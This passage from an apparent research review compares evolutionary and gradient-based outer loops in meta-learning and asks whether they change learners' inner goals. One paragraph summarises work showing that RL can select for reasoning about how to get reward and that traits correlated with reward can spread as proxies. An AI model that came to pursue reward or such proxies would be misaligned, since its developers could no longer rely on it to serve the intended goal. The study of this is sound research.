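A method can follow the gradient on average without estimating it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple evolutionary process. The process repeatedly adds a Gaussian mutation $\epsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, to a single network. It keeps the mutation if the loss $U$ does not rise, and keeps it with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$ if the loss rises by $\Delta U$, where a larger $\beta$ means stricter selection.

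For small mutations, $\Delta U$ is about $\epsilon\cdot\nabla U$. If the process kept every mutation, the average movement would be zero, because opposite mutations are equally likely. Selection removes a fraction $\beta\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla U$ of the uphill ones and none of the downhill ones, so the average movement per step becomes

$$-\beta\;\mathbb E\big[\epsilon\,(\epsilon\cdot\nabla U)\;;\;\epsilon\cdot\nabla U>0\big]=-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U .$$

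The factor of one half appears because the expectation counts only mutations that raise the loss. The process therefore follows gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise of equal size in every direction. If it rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step is $-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$. This step also points down the gradient, but its length is the same on steep and shallow slopes.

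Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks learning a single sine curve. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average weights from 100 independent evolutionary runs were almost identical to those from gradient descent, though the individual runs were much noisier. In a network of this size, an accepted mutation moves the weights about $0.8\sigma$ down the gradient but has a total length of about $87\sigma$. On a shallow network with $\beta=1000$, single runs looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs followed it.

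Whitelam and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce the same networks, which therefore generalise in the same way. If this applied to outer loops, replacing a meta-gradient with evolution could not change the inner goal. But the proof assumes very small mutations, a single network and a loss that depends only on the weights. An experimenter could meet the last condition by fixing the tasks and random seeds, but a genetic algorithm with a competing population does not meet the single-network condition. Whitelam and colleagues also say that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

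Averaging over runs is also a weak point. Where the loss surface forks, some runs may take one branch and some the other, so the average network lies on neither. A single run of an outer loop follows only one branch, and learners on different branches could have different inner goals.

### Wide perturbations favour robust parameters

With a wide $\sigma$, the evolution strategy's target really is different. The blurred score is approximately

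$$\tilde F_\sigma(\theta)\approx F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2F(\theta).$$

When $F$ is a reward, the curvature at a peak is negative, and more negative at a sharp peak than at a broad one. Blurring therefore lowers a sharp peak more, so a broad peak that starts slightly lower can end up higher.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed how the perturbation size $\sigma$ affects where an evolution strategy ends up on simple two-parameter landscapes. One landscape was a hill with a zero-reward hole in place of its summit. With $\sigma=0.16$, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, because most of its perturbations landed on the high ground around the hole. With $\sigma=0.002$, it stopped at the edge, as gradient ascent did. On a slope with several small peaks, it passed all of them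 and reached the highest area with $\sigma=0.16$, but got stuck on the first with $\sigma=0.002$. On a ridge that narrowed as it rose, the strategy did worse with a larger $\sigma$, because it could not follow the ridge to the top.

Lehman and colleagues then compared three methods on a simulated humanoid learning to walk, again without an inner loop. Each method trained ten networks of about 167,000 weights to a reward of about 6,000. The evolution strategy used $\sigma=0.02$. The genetic algorithm, from Such and colleagues, used mutations of 0.00224 because larger ones destabilised it. The third method was TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that follows an estimated gradient and does not perturb the weights. Lehman and colleagues made 1,000 perturbed copies of each trained network and divided the median copy's reward by the original's.

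With perturbations of 0.02, the evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their reward than TRPO's or the genetic algorithm's. TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's networks faced only the small mutations they had evolved with. The gradient method therefore fell between the two evolutionary methods, which is evidence against treating "evolutionary" as a single category when predicting what kind of network a method will find.

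*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the evolution strategy's estimate and the finite-difference estimate of the gradient converge as the number of parameters $P$ grows. The lengths of the perturbations help reconcile this with the robustness result. With 167,000 parameters and $\sigma=0.02$, almost every perturbation has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt P$, or about 8.2. The evolution strategy then resembles a finite-difference method with very long steps, and averaging over such steps still smooths the score.

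This matters for inner goals because, when two learners have different goals but the same score, small changes to the weights might degrade one sooner than the other. An evolution strategy with a wide search distribution would favour the more robust learner. Lehman and colleagues did not test goals, and they left open whether networks that withstand changes to their weights also withstand changes to their environment.

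### Populations that evolve how they mutate

Robustness can also evolve indirectly in a population, because a parent whose offspring often fail leaves few descendants. Frans and Witkowski (2021) argue in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* that populations with many surviving lineages also select for the capacity to learn. In their method, learning is the improvement of a lineage through mutation and selection, with no separate inner loop. Each genome carries numbers that affect how its offspring mutate.

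In the simplest task, a genome consists of two numbers, $X$ and $R$, and its score is $X$. Its offspring inherit $X$ plus Gaussian noise scaled by $1.05^R$, and $R$ plus unscaled Gaussian noise. $R$ does not affect a genome's own score, but a larger $R$ gives its offspring a better chance of a big improvement. With 1,000 offspring per generation and many surviving lineages, $R$ rose steadily and the score improved faster and faster. When only the best genome survived each generation, the score was higher at first but later fell behind, and $R$ showed no clear trend.

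The difference comes from inheritance. In the population, the highest-scoring offspring tend to have parents with a large $R$, which they inherit. When all the offspring have the same parent, the size of their jumps in $X$ depends on that parent's $R$, not on the new value of $R$ that each one receives, so selecting the best $X$ gives no information about $R$.

A second task placed patches of reward on a grid of zeros and reshuffled their values every ten generations. Each genome had a position and 16 numbers that set the probability of jumping different distances. The population evolved to stay put or to jump 9 to 10 units, the distance to the neighbouring patches. When the values never changed, it evolved to mutate as little as possible. Frans and Witkowski then moved the genomes to a harder grid where only 10% of the patches were valuable and none were near the centre. The population from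 the changing grid did best, and the one from the static grid got stuck in the centre.

In the last task, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach a target that moved every 50 generations during training. The table gives the scores 50 generations after a switch to an unseen target. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training before the new target | Best score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
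| Population, moving target | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Single best genome, moving target | −10.84 | −34.59 |
| Population, fixed target | −5.20 | −5.20 |
| Random drift | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| None | −2.24 | −9.98 |

The population trained on moving targets had by far the best average, but the best individual came from the population with no previous training. Frans and Witkowski suggest that the trained population had evolved to mutate within a narrower range, which prevented bad offspring but also kept it from reaching the best solution. On this task, evolution more clearly produced reliable offspring than fast learners.

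The paper also calls evolution strategies greedy, but the baseline in its experiments was the single best genome, not the weighted average that defines an evolution strategy. For the task with $X$ and $R$, the criticism still follows from the smoothing formula. The score is $X$, so its slope with respect to $R$ is zero and an evolution strategy would get no signal to raise $R$. Greediness in this sense depends on the horizon of the score, and there would be a signal to raise $R$ if the score were the best $X$ after ten more rounds of mutation and selection. In the sine-wave problem, $F$ already measures the error after learning, so an evolution strategy selects for learning ability as directly as the other outer loops.

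### Gradient training as a spread of traits

Other researchers start from gradient training and describe it in the language of selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the possible outputs of a language model as a population. Each output has a score $s$ for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. A training update multiplies the probability of each output by a factor $\omega$, whose average is 1. If the update also changes the trait scores by $\Delta s$, the average level of the trait changes by

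$$\Delta T=\mathbb E[\omega(s+\Delta s)]-\mathbb E[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb E[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Whether a text agrees with the user does not depend on the model's weights, so the last term is zero for traits like this one. Suppose half of the outputs agree with the user, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.1 and the probability of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of agreeing outputs rises from 50% to 55%.

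A trait can spread even if it is not part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues rewarded only output quality in a small simulated model, and traits that correlated with quality also spread. They then trained a half-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic questions that included a user's hint, rewarding only correct answers. Their estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the change in how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers. Traits that spread this way could become proxies if the model came to pursue them.

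However, the Price equation is an identity that holds for any update that changes probabilities, including a random one, so a good fit does not show that gradient descent works like natural selection. The informative question is what determines $\omega$. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives this for reinforcement learning on language models. The probability of an answer changes in proportion to its current probability times a kind of fitness, plus noise, much as in the replicator equations of population biology. But this fitness also includes terms that link each answer to the others, because their probabilities all depend on the same weights. Reinforcing one answer can therefore raise the probability of a similar one that received no reward.

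*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when reinforcement learning would select for reasoning about how to get reward, and not just for behaviour that happens to earn it. In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) also uses the language of selection, but for computations inside an LLM that gain or lose influence.

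These accounts make it hard to argue that only evolution selects for traits. They do not show that evolution and gradient descent would select the same traits, because two optimizers can satisfy the Price equation with different values of $\omega$.

### Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and natural selection

Among selection methods, evolution strategies differ least from gradient descent. With a narrow $\sigma$ and a smooth score, an evolution strategy is gradient descent with extra noise, so any difference in the inner goal would have to come from that noise. With a wide $\sigma$, it optimises a different score, and an experimenter can test whether this matters by varying $\sigma$ alone.

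Genetic algorithms differ from the gradient more than evolution strategies do. They can keep several kinds of learner in the population at once, and if genomes control their own mutations, selection can also act on how they mutate. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues uses a fixed mutation rule, so it can evolve only parameters that tolerate or exploit the mutations that rule produces. None of the proofs here covers a population whose members compete and undergo large mutations.

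Natural selection is even further from gradient descent. Organisms recombine their genes, split into species and change the environment that selects them, so there is no fixed $F$ whose gradient a proof could use. Whitelam and colleagues' result therefore cannot show that human evolution was a form of gradient descent.

Critics of the evolution analogy often also point out that natural selection acts on genes that set up a brain's learning, whereas ordinary gradient descent acts directly on the weights that produce behaviour. This difference concerns what the optimizer sets, not how it computes its updates. Like natural selection, a meta-gradient that sets starting weights leaves the rest to learning within the lifetime, while a genetic algorithm without an inner loop acts on behaviour directly. An experiment that changes the outer optimizer but keeps the same inner learner can therefore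 test only the part of the critics' argument that concerns the search method.

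## Comparisons on learned starting weights

Starting weights are well suited to comparing outer loops because MAML, an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm can all set them for the same gradient learner.

### Sine waves

On the sine-wave task, Fernando and colleagues found that their genetic algorithm and evolution strategy did about as well as MAML after the same number of outer updates, and so with the same amount of data. The evolved networks also fitted a new wave faster than a network pretrained on all the waves at once. In that test, the curves for MAML and the pretrained network came from Finn and colleagues.

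After 20,000 generations, the evolution strategy's starting network produced a sine wave before it received any data. That alone is weak evidence of learning to learn, because the best network that cannot learn also produces a sine wave, with a mean squared error of about 3. The speed at which the evolved network moved from its starting wave to a new one is better evidence.

The errors were similar, but each update of the evolution strategy took 25 times as many inner gradient steps as one of MAML's. Fernando and colleagues themselves describe MAML as more data-efficient in simple cases. The evolutionary methods may also have had more parameters to adjust. The evolution strategy learned a separate smoothing radius for every weight, and the general version of the algorithm gives each genome its own inner learning rate, which MAML keeps fixed.

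Song and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the same task. They used an evolution strategy in the outer loop but kept the exact gradient for the inner step, with the same step size of 0.01 as Finn and colleagues. Finn and colleagues had reported an error of about 0.5 after one inner step on five points. Averaged over three runs, the evolution strategy approached that level, but it needed a surprisingly large number of outer updates for such a simple problem. Song and colleagues conclude that using gradients is more efficient where they are available. Their comparison relies on a published MAML figure, and they note that the number of updates used to obtain it is unknown.

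### Handwritten characters

*Distributed Evolution Strategies Using TPUs for Meta-Learning* (Sheng and He, 2020) compares an evolution strategy with backpropagation on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters. The learner is a prototypical network, which turns each image into a vector, averages the vectors for each class, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The outer loop sets the weights that produce the vectors. These weights stay fixed within a task, where the only learning is the averaging, so both outer optimizers work with the same inner loop.

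With five examples per class, the best evolved network reached 99.1% accuracy, against 99.6% with backpropagation. With one example, the figures were 97.3% and 98.7%. Sheng and He call the five-example gap almost negligible, but the evolved network made about twice as many errors in both cases. The evolved network was also narrower, with 16 channels per layer instead of 64, and needed a population of 16,384. With 64 channels and a population of 64, evolution still reached 98.4%.

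Accuracy varied with the smoothing radius $\sigma$. In one set of runs, it was 62% with $\sigma=0.001$, 98.7% with 0.01 and 97.1% with 0.1, but fell to the level of random guessing with 0.25. Sheng and He raised the outer step size in proportion to $\sigma$, so the differences could come from either or both.

### The four-corners task

In reinforcement learning the inner loop has to collect its own data, which makes it harder to change one loop without changing the other. In the four-corners task, for example, an agent moves around a square where one corner, different in each task, holds a reward that the agent sees only when it gets close. The agent has 20 trial runs, called rollouts, before the inner loop updates its weights. Earlier researchers designed the task to expose weak exploration in MAML.

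In the basic version of ES-MAML, Song and colleagues used an evolution strategy in both loops. The agent tries $K=20$ perturbed copies of the starting weights $\theta$, and the inner loop then moves the weights to

$$U(\theta)=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{K\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f(\theta+\sigma h_i)\,h_i ,$$

where $f$ is the total reward from a rollout and each $h_i$ is a random perturbation. The outer loop found starting weights whose perturbed copies walk in different directions. Some copies reach the right corner, and the update moves the weights towards them. MAML with policy gradients (gradients estimated from the rewards of randomised actions) explored too little to find the corner unless researchers modified it.

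Song and colleagues attribute the difference to where the randomness enters. Under MAML, one policy produces all 20 rollouts, and they differ only because its actions are random. Suppose each random action pushes the agent about $s$, independently of the others. After 200 steps the pushes mostly cancel, leaving the agent about $14s$ from where it started. A perturbed weight that adds a push of $s$ in the same direction at every step would carry it $200s$. To see every corner, a MAML agent has to learn a single policy that takes it on a circuit past all of them, which is hard.

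Song and colleagues' other runs also support this inner-loop explanation, because they changed the inner loop and kept the evolution strategy as the outer loop. With only five or ten rollouts, the basic version got worse, and replacing its inner step with hill climbing improved the results. Adding heavy penalties for wrong corners made the basic version much worse. Its noisy inner step could produce a policy that earned large penalties or one that did not explore. Hill climbing avoided both problems because it keeps a change only if the reward does not fall. The outer score and outer optimizer were the same with both inner steps, so the lack of exploration need not reflect a goal of avoiding penalties.

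MAML's outer gradient could also be at fault. If $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a rollout $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ its reward, the derivative of a policy-gradient inner step is

$$\nabla U=I+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[R\,\nabla^2\log p_\theta\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[R\,\nabla\log p_\theta\,(\nabla\log p_\theta)^{\top}\big].$$

The last term, which the original MAML left out, accounts for how the starting weights affect the data the agent collects. It can reward a starting policy for finding useful data, even if that policy itself gets a low return. Song and colleagues describe policy-gradient MAML as using circular routes on this task. A modified meta-gradient method can therefore learn to explore, so under-exploration is not inherent to following a gradient in the outer loop.

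In a simpler task, the agent looks for a target point on a square and receives a reward at every step that depends on its distance from the target. MAML's agent made many tiny movements and used the changes in reward to triangulate the target. ES-MAML's perturbed copies moved in different directions, and the inner step compared their total rewards. The two agents explored very differently despite having the same goal, so a difference in exploration is poor evidence of a difference in goals.

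### Walking and running robots

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Distribution of Exploration Parameters Learned by Evolution Strategies* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2020) both compared an evolution strategy with MAML on locomotion. The methods differed in their inner loops as well as their outer loops, and MAML's inner step was always a policy gradient.

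| Comparison | Inner step under the evolution strategy | Other changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues, simulated robots | Evolution strategy or hill climbing | Actions without randomness; linear policies in some runs |
| Shen and colleagues, simulated robots | DDPG, a reinforcement learning method that reuses old experience | A learned perturbation size for every weight; up to 64 parallel workers |
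| Song and colleagues, four-legged robot | Hill climbing on batches of noisy trials | Actions without randomness; linear policies possible |

Song and colleagues tested four simulated robot bodies and two network designs, with three runs for most methods. The agent had to run either at a target speed or in a target direction. MAML generally did better on the speed tasks, and ES-MAML did as well or better on the direction tasks. With very few rollouts, MAML could be highly unstable, and some of its runs failed completely.

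ES-MAML did this with much less information. With five rollouts of 200 steps, its inner step used five total rewards, one for each rollout, while MAML's used 1,000 individual steps. This might explain why the results differed between the tasks, because there are only two directions to choose from, while a speed can take any value. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

An appendix to Song and colleagues' paper comes closer to a matched comparison, because it keeps the evolution strategy as the inner step and varies only the outer update. One version differentiates the inner step as MAML does, estimating the second derivatives from perturbations. On a simulated four-legged "ant", it learned more slowly than a version that left out the second derivatives. On the four corners task it did slightly better, but with wide error bars. Song and colleagues blame noise in the second derivatives.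 They also compared the version without second derivatives with standard ES-MAML. The version without second derivatives learned slightly faster on the ant for the same number of rollouts, but on the cheetah, with five rollouts per adaptation, it never reached scores similar to those of standard ES-MAML. The ranking of outer updates therefore depended on the task, even with the same inner step. All these versions estimate their gradients from perturbations, so the appendix does not test backpropagation.

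Shen and colleagues' evolution strategy learned the speed tasks faster than MAML and got better results, especially with 64 workers. Each worker collected as much experience per task as MAML did, so 64 workers collected 64 times as much. On the direction tasks, their method reached an average return of 400 on the cheetah after about 3,000 iterations. It did less well on the ant, where MAML reached about 480 after about 600 iterations. When they used three inner gradient updates instead of one, their method improved and MAML failed to learn.

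That failure gives the evolution strategy a practical advantage, because it does not differentiate the inner updates. It is harder to say how general this advantage is, since Shen and colleagues tested it on one task and describe their own method as difficult to tune. They also report that Fernando and colleagues' method failed on these robots. However, they describe that method as an evolution strategy, whereas Fernando and colleagues' cheetah experiments used a genetic algorithm with 500 members.

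The real robot needed only 50 rollouts, or 150 seconds of data, to adapt to a low battery and a 500-gram load on one side. Its inner step tries a batch of perturbed policies and keeps the best. MAML cannot use this step, because picking the best of a batch is not differentiable. Engineers can benefit from an outer loop that works with more kinds of inner learner, but when the inner learners differ, a better result is little evidence about the outer loop itself. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Policy Optimization via Zeroth-Order Estimation* (2025) also uses perturbations in both loops, for the control of linear systems.

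*Evolvability ES* (Gajewski, Clune and colleagues, 2019) changed the outer score as well as the optimizer. Its evolution strategy looks for weights whose random mutations produce the greatest variety of behaviour, such as different final positions after a run, without rewarding any particular direction. The paper reports that the method performed competitively with MAML and found solutions with "distinct properties". MAML maximises reward after a gradient step, so the difference in score could explain those properties even if the choice of optimizer had no effect.

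### Discount factors on the simulated cheetah

The clearest difference in inner goals comes from an experiment without a meta-gradient. In Fernando and colleagues' cheetah tasks, the genetic algorithm set the starting weights, the learning rate, the discount factor and the movements that the agent's 12 actions produce. The inner loop then trained the agent to maximise

$$r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots,$$

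where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the task with alternating directions, $\gamma$ went to the bottom of its range (0.92) when offspring inherited starting weights, and to the top (0.9999) when they inherited learned weights.

This difference is in the inner goal, because the discount factor $\gamma$ is part of what the inner loop maximises. With $\gamma = 0.92$, the agent looks ahead only about an eighth of a simulated second. The update formula cannot explain the difference, since both groups used the same genetic algorithm.

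The outer score was the undiscounted sum of rewards over ten episodes. An inner discount factor of 0.9999 matches that score much more closely than 0.92 does, yet the learners with 0.92 scored far better. Selection for a high outer score therefore favoured an inner goal that matched the score less well. This mismatch probably did little harm on a task that rewards speed, because an agent that runs fast now is usually well placed to keep running fast. It could matter more on tasks where an agent has to give up reward now to get more later.

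The inheritance rule also changed how much the inner goal mattered. The agent took one gradient step every 40 simulation steps, so it took 750 gradient steps in a lifetime of ten episodes. At the Lamarckian learning rate of 0.00001, the rates for those steps add up to 0.0075, while a single Baldwinian step had a rate of 0.005 to 0.01. If the gradients were of similar size, a Lamarckian learner changed about as much in its lifetime as a Baldwinian one did in one step. The Lamarckian learner's behaviour would then have come almost entirely from inherited weights. Its discount factor would have had little effect on that behaviour, so selection on the discount factor may also have been weak.

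A low learning rate makes sense for learners that carry their weights from one episode to the next, because the directions alternate and fast learning in one episode would undo the gait needed in the next. The Baldwinian learners had only 75 gradient steps in each episode to find the right direction, so they needed to learn fast.

The comparison is confounded because the Lamarckian group differed in two ways. Its learners kept their weights between episodes and also passed them on to offspring. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding a group that keeps its weights between episodes but discards them before reproduction. The published cheetah results do not include such a group.

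Having only two runs for each inheritance rule limits the claim further. Even the two Baldwinian runs had different set-ups, because one also evolved a mask that set which weights could learn. The population of 500 does not make up for the small number of runs, because its members share ancestors and a chance event early in a run can affect all of them. The contrast is large, but showing how reliably each inheritance rule produces its discount factor would require repeated runs of the same set-up.

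### Newer work on inheritance and evolved starting weights

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) suggests that the effect of inheritance depends on the task. The study applied one evolutionary algorithm to graph problems, with a local search in place of a learning network. When the task was to find the largest set of nodes with no links between them, Baldwinian evolution found sets of 42.1 nodes on average on one type of large random graph, and Lamarckian evolution found sets of 37.8. When the task was to split the nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them, the averages on the same type of graph were almost identical, at 23,857 and 23,862 links.

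*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) reports very similar results whether networks passed on or discarded the weight changes they made during an episode. This is compatible with the cheetah result, because inherited learning is a handicap when the next task demands the opposite behaviour but may matter little when the task stays the same. Neither paper tested whether inheritance changed an inner goal. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) compares three combinations of update method and inheritance rule, and explicitly does not treat the results as a test of the optimizers alone.

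Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, returned to evolving starting weights for a gradient learner. Their network learns the attributes of plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. In each generation, every network trains for 100 epochs (passes through the data), the genetic algorithm selects networks by their performance after training, and the offspring inherit the weights their parents had before training. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 epochs to reach the target accuracy, compared with 1,597 from random weights. With a population of 100, evolution used about 40 million epochs of training.

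Before training, the evolved network performed no better than a random one, so evolution had not simply stored the answers in the starting weights. Ordinary networks learn broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish, but this order disappeared in the evolved networks as evolution progressed.

Midler and Pan Vazquez attribute these effects to evolution. But when they trained the network with the same genetic algorithm and no inner loop, it learned the categories in the ordinary order, as it did under gradient descent. The unusual order appeared only when the genetic algorithm scored networks after they had learned. MAML also scores networks after they have learned, but they did not run it on this task, so the unusual order could come from having two loops rather than from using evolution in the outer one.

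## Comparisons on learned optimizers and learning-rate schedules

Most inner loops in the starting-weight experiments were short, often a single gradient step. A learning-rate schedule has to guide training for thousands of steps, and so does a learned optimizer, which is an update rule whose own parameters the outer loop sets. Backpropagating through runs this long, or even scoring them, takes a lot of compute, so most outer loops use short windows of training steps. The window length can matter more than the choice between backpropagation and evolution, so the most informative experiments vary the two separately.

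### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that an outer loop with a short horizon lowers the learning rate too early. They analysed a simple model of neural network training, in which the loss is steeper in some directions than in others and every gradient is noisy:

$$\hat L(\phi)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,(\phi_i-c_i)^2 .$$

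Here $h_i$ is the curvature along weight $\phi_i$, and $c_i$ is a random minimum with mean zero and variance $s_i^2$. It changes at every step, much as a new batch of data would shift the minimum. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the mean square of a weight to

$$(1-\eta h_i)^2\;\mathbb E[\phi_i^2]+\eta^2h_i^2s_i^2 .$$

The first term shrinks the weight towards zero, which is its best value on average. The second is noise that the step adds. A high learning rate speeds up progress in the shallow directions, where it is slow, but adds noise in the steep ones.

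An example with two weights shows the consequences. The steep weight starts at 1, with curvature 1 and noise variance 1, and the shallow weight starts at 10, with curvature 0.01 and no noise. Each contributes 0.5 to the starting loss, leaving out a constant that no schedule can reduce. At each step, one schedule uses the learning rate that minimises the expected loss after that step. The other holds the rate at 1 for 200 steps and then lowers it to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/51.

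| Steps taken | Loss, best rate for the next step | Loss, rate held at 1 and then lowered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

With a rate of 1, the steep weight jumps to a new random minimum at every step, which adds 0.5 to the loss, while the shallow weight shrinks by 1% per step. Lowering the rate averages out the jumps, which reduces the loss at once, but it also nearly stops the shallow weight from shrinking. The greedy schedule lowers the rate from about 0.5 to below 0.02 and leaves the shallow weight above 9. An outer loop that compared the two schedules at any point in the first 200 steps would select the greedy one, which ends with more than 20 times the loss of the other.

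Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 weights, where the schedules also set the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next). After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with the greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250. The last schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps and then began to lower it.

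The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, lowering the learning rate has no short-term benefit, and the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. If every direction has the same curvature and noise, no direction converges more slowly than the others, and Wu and colleagues proved that the greedy learning rate is then optimal for gradient descent without momentum. Neural network training usually has both noise and uneven curvature.

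They found the same bias in a small network trained on MNIST, using a meta-gradient to set the initial learning rate and how fast it decayed. The decay exponents for horizons of 100 and 20,000 steps differed by more than two orders of magnitude. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule learned with the 100-step horizon gave a training loss over a thousand times higher than the full-horizon schedule. Removing the noise by using a single batch for a five-step lookahead did not solve the problem, as the resulting learning rates were so high that training became unstable.

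A short-horizon schedule is tuned to a proxy for final loss. Loss in the near future usually goes along with final loss, but the schedule reduces near-term loss even when this makes final loss worse. The proxy is in the score that the experimenter chose, so any outer optimizer that minimised this score well would favour the same kind of schedule. The inner learner's goal is unchanged, because it descends the same training loss under either schedule.

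Wu and colleagues also warn that a poor outer optimizer can get stuck at settings that happen to work, so improving it could make the trained network worse. This complicates comparisons between outer optimizers, because a method that is less effective at optimizing a truncated score may produce the better learner.

### Why long windows break backpropagation

Longer windows reduce the bias but can make the outer score too rugged for a gradient to be useful. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single weight $w$ and the loss $w^2(w-3)(w-4)$, which has a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one at about 3.6. The weight starts at −1.2, and the outer loop sets the momentum. With low momentum, the weight settles in the shallow minimum. With slightly more, it rolls past that minimum into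 the deeper one, and with more still it swings between the two before settling in one of them. The loss after a few steps is a smooth function of the momentum, but after many steps it has near-jumps, because a tiny change in momentum can change where the weight ends up.

Neural networks can be just as sensitive. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer. They repeated this with 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, using the same random numbers each time. The runs began almost identically but ended with drastically different networks.

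Short windows failed differently. When the outer loop tuned Adam's learning rate on MNIST from a starting value close to the best one, very short windows made it lower the rate, and the outer loss rose. The sum of the short-window gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient. With windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the outer loop raised the rate and the loss fell.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces the instability to the long products of $A_k$ matrices in the meta-gradient, which grow exponentially if the largest eigenvalues are typically above 1. An evolution strategy avoids this growth when the score is bounded. If the score lies between $-B$ and $B$, a single estimate $F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon/\sigma$ cannot be longer than $B\,\|\epsilon\|/\sigma$, no matter how long the lifetime is.

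For a learned optimizer training a small MNIST network, the outer score was smooth along many random directions through the parameters. The paper shows one direction, chosen from ten candidates because it was unstable. Along that direction, the variance of the meta-gradient grew modestly at some points and exponentially at others.

The same paper shows that the window length alone can change what a system learns to do. The experimenters rewarded a simulated four-legged "ant" for moving and backpropagated that reward through 400 steps of simulated physics to the weights of its control network, without an inner loop. With short windows, the ant typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. With long windows it learned nothing useful, and in a narrow range of lengths in between it learned to walk. The optimizer and the reward were the same throughout. The window length is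 enough to explain the difference between lunging and walking, without assuming that the lunging ant valued staying upright over travelling.

### Combining the two estimates

Since backpropagation works better on smooth parts of the outer score and evolution strategies on rugged parts, Metz and colleagues used both in their 2018 experiments. They replaced the outer score with its blurred version and estimated the gradient of that in two ways. One estimate, $g_{\text{bp}}$, averages backpropagated gradients at randomly perturbed meta-parameters. The other, $g_{\text{es}}$, is the usual evolution strategy estimate from the same perturbations. They then weighted each by the inverse of its variance:

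$$g=\frac{g_{\text{bp}}/v_{\text{bp}}+g_{\text{es}}/v_{\text{es}}}{1/v_{\text{bp}}+1/v_{\text{es}}} .$$

The one-weight learner illustrates how the weighting adapts. At $\eta=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the evolution strategy estimate from a mirrored pair has a variance of about 0.19. On the smooth score, backpropagating at the same two points and averaging gives a variance of about 0.002, so backpropagation receives 99% of the weight. Adding the ripple raises backpropagation's variance to about 0.5 but barely affects the evolution strategy, which then receives 72% of the weight. Both estimates have the same average, so shifting weight between them does not change the target.

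The relative variance of the two gradient estimates changed far more in practice. The outer loop trained a neural network of about 1,000 parameters to compute the update for each weight of an image classifier. Early in outer training, the backpropagated estimate had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than the evolution strategy's, but later its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher.

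Metz and colleagues then retrained the learned optimizer with each of the two estimates alone, keeping the same architecture and image-classification tasks, which makes this close to a matched comparison. The combined estimate was more stable and produced better optimizers than either alone. They also tried fixed windows in place of their schedule, which lengthened the window from 50 to 10,000 steps during outer training. Windows of 10 and 100 steps converged poorly, and windows of 1,000 gave highly variable results.

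They compared these optimizers by their scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two estimates produce rules that move the weights to different places. Changing the score did have that effect. An optimizer whose outer score was training loss reduced that loss quickly but did poorly on new images. One scored on validation loss, measured on images outside the training data, reached a lower test loss than tuned standard optimizers.

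### Persistent Evolution Strategies

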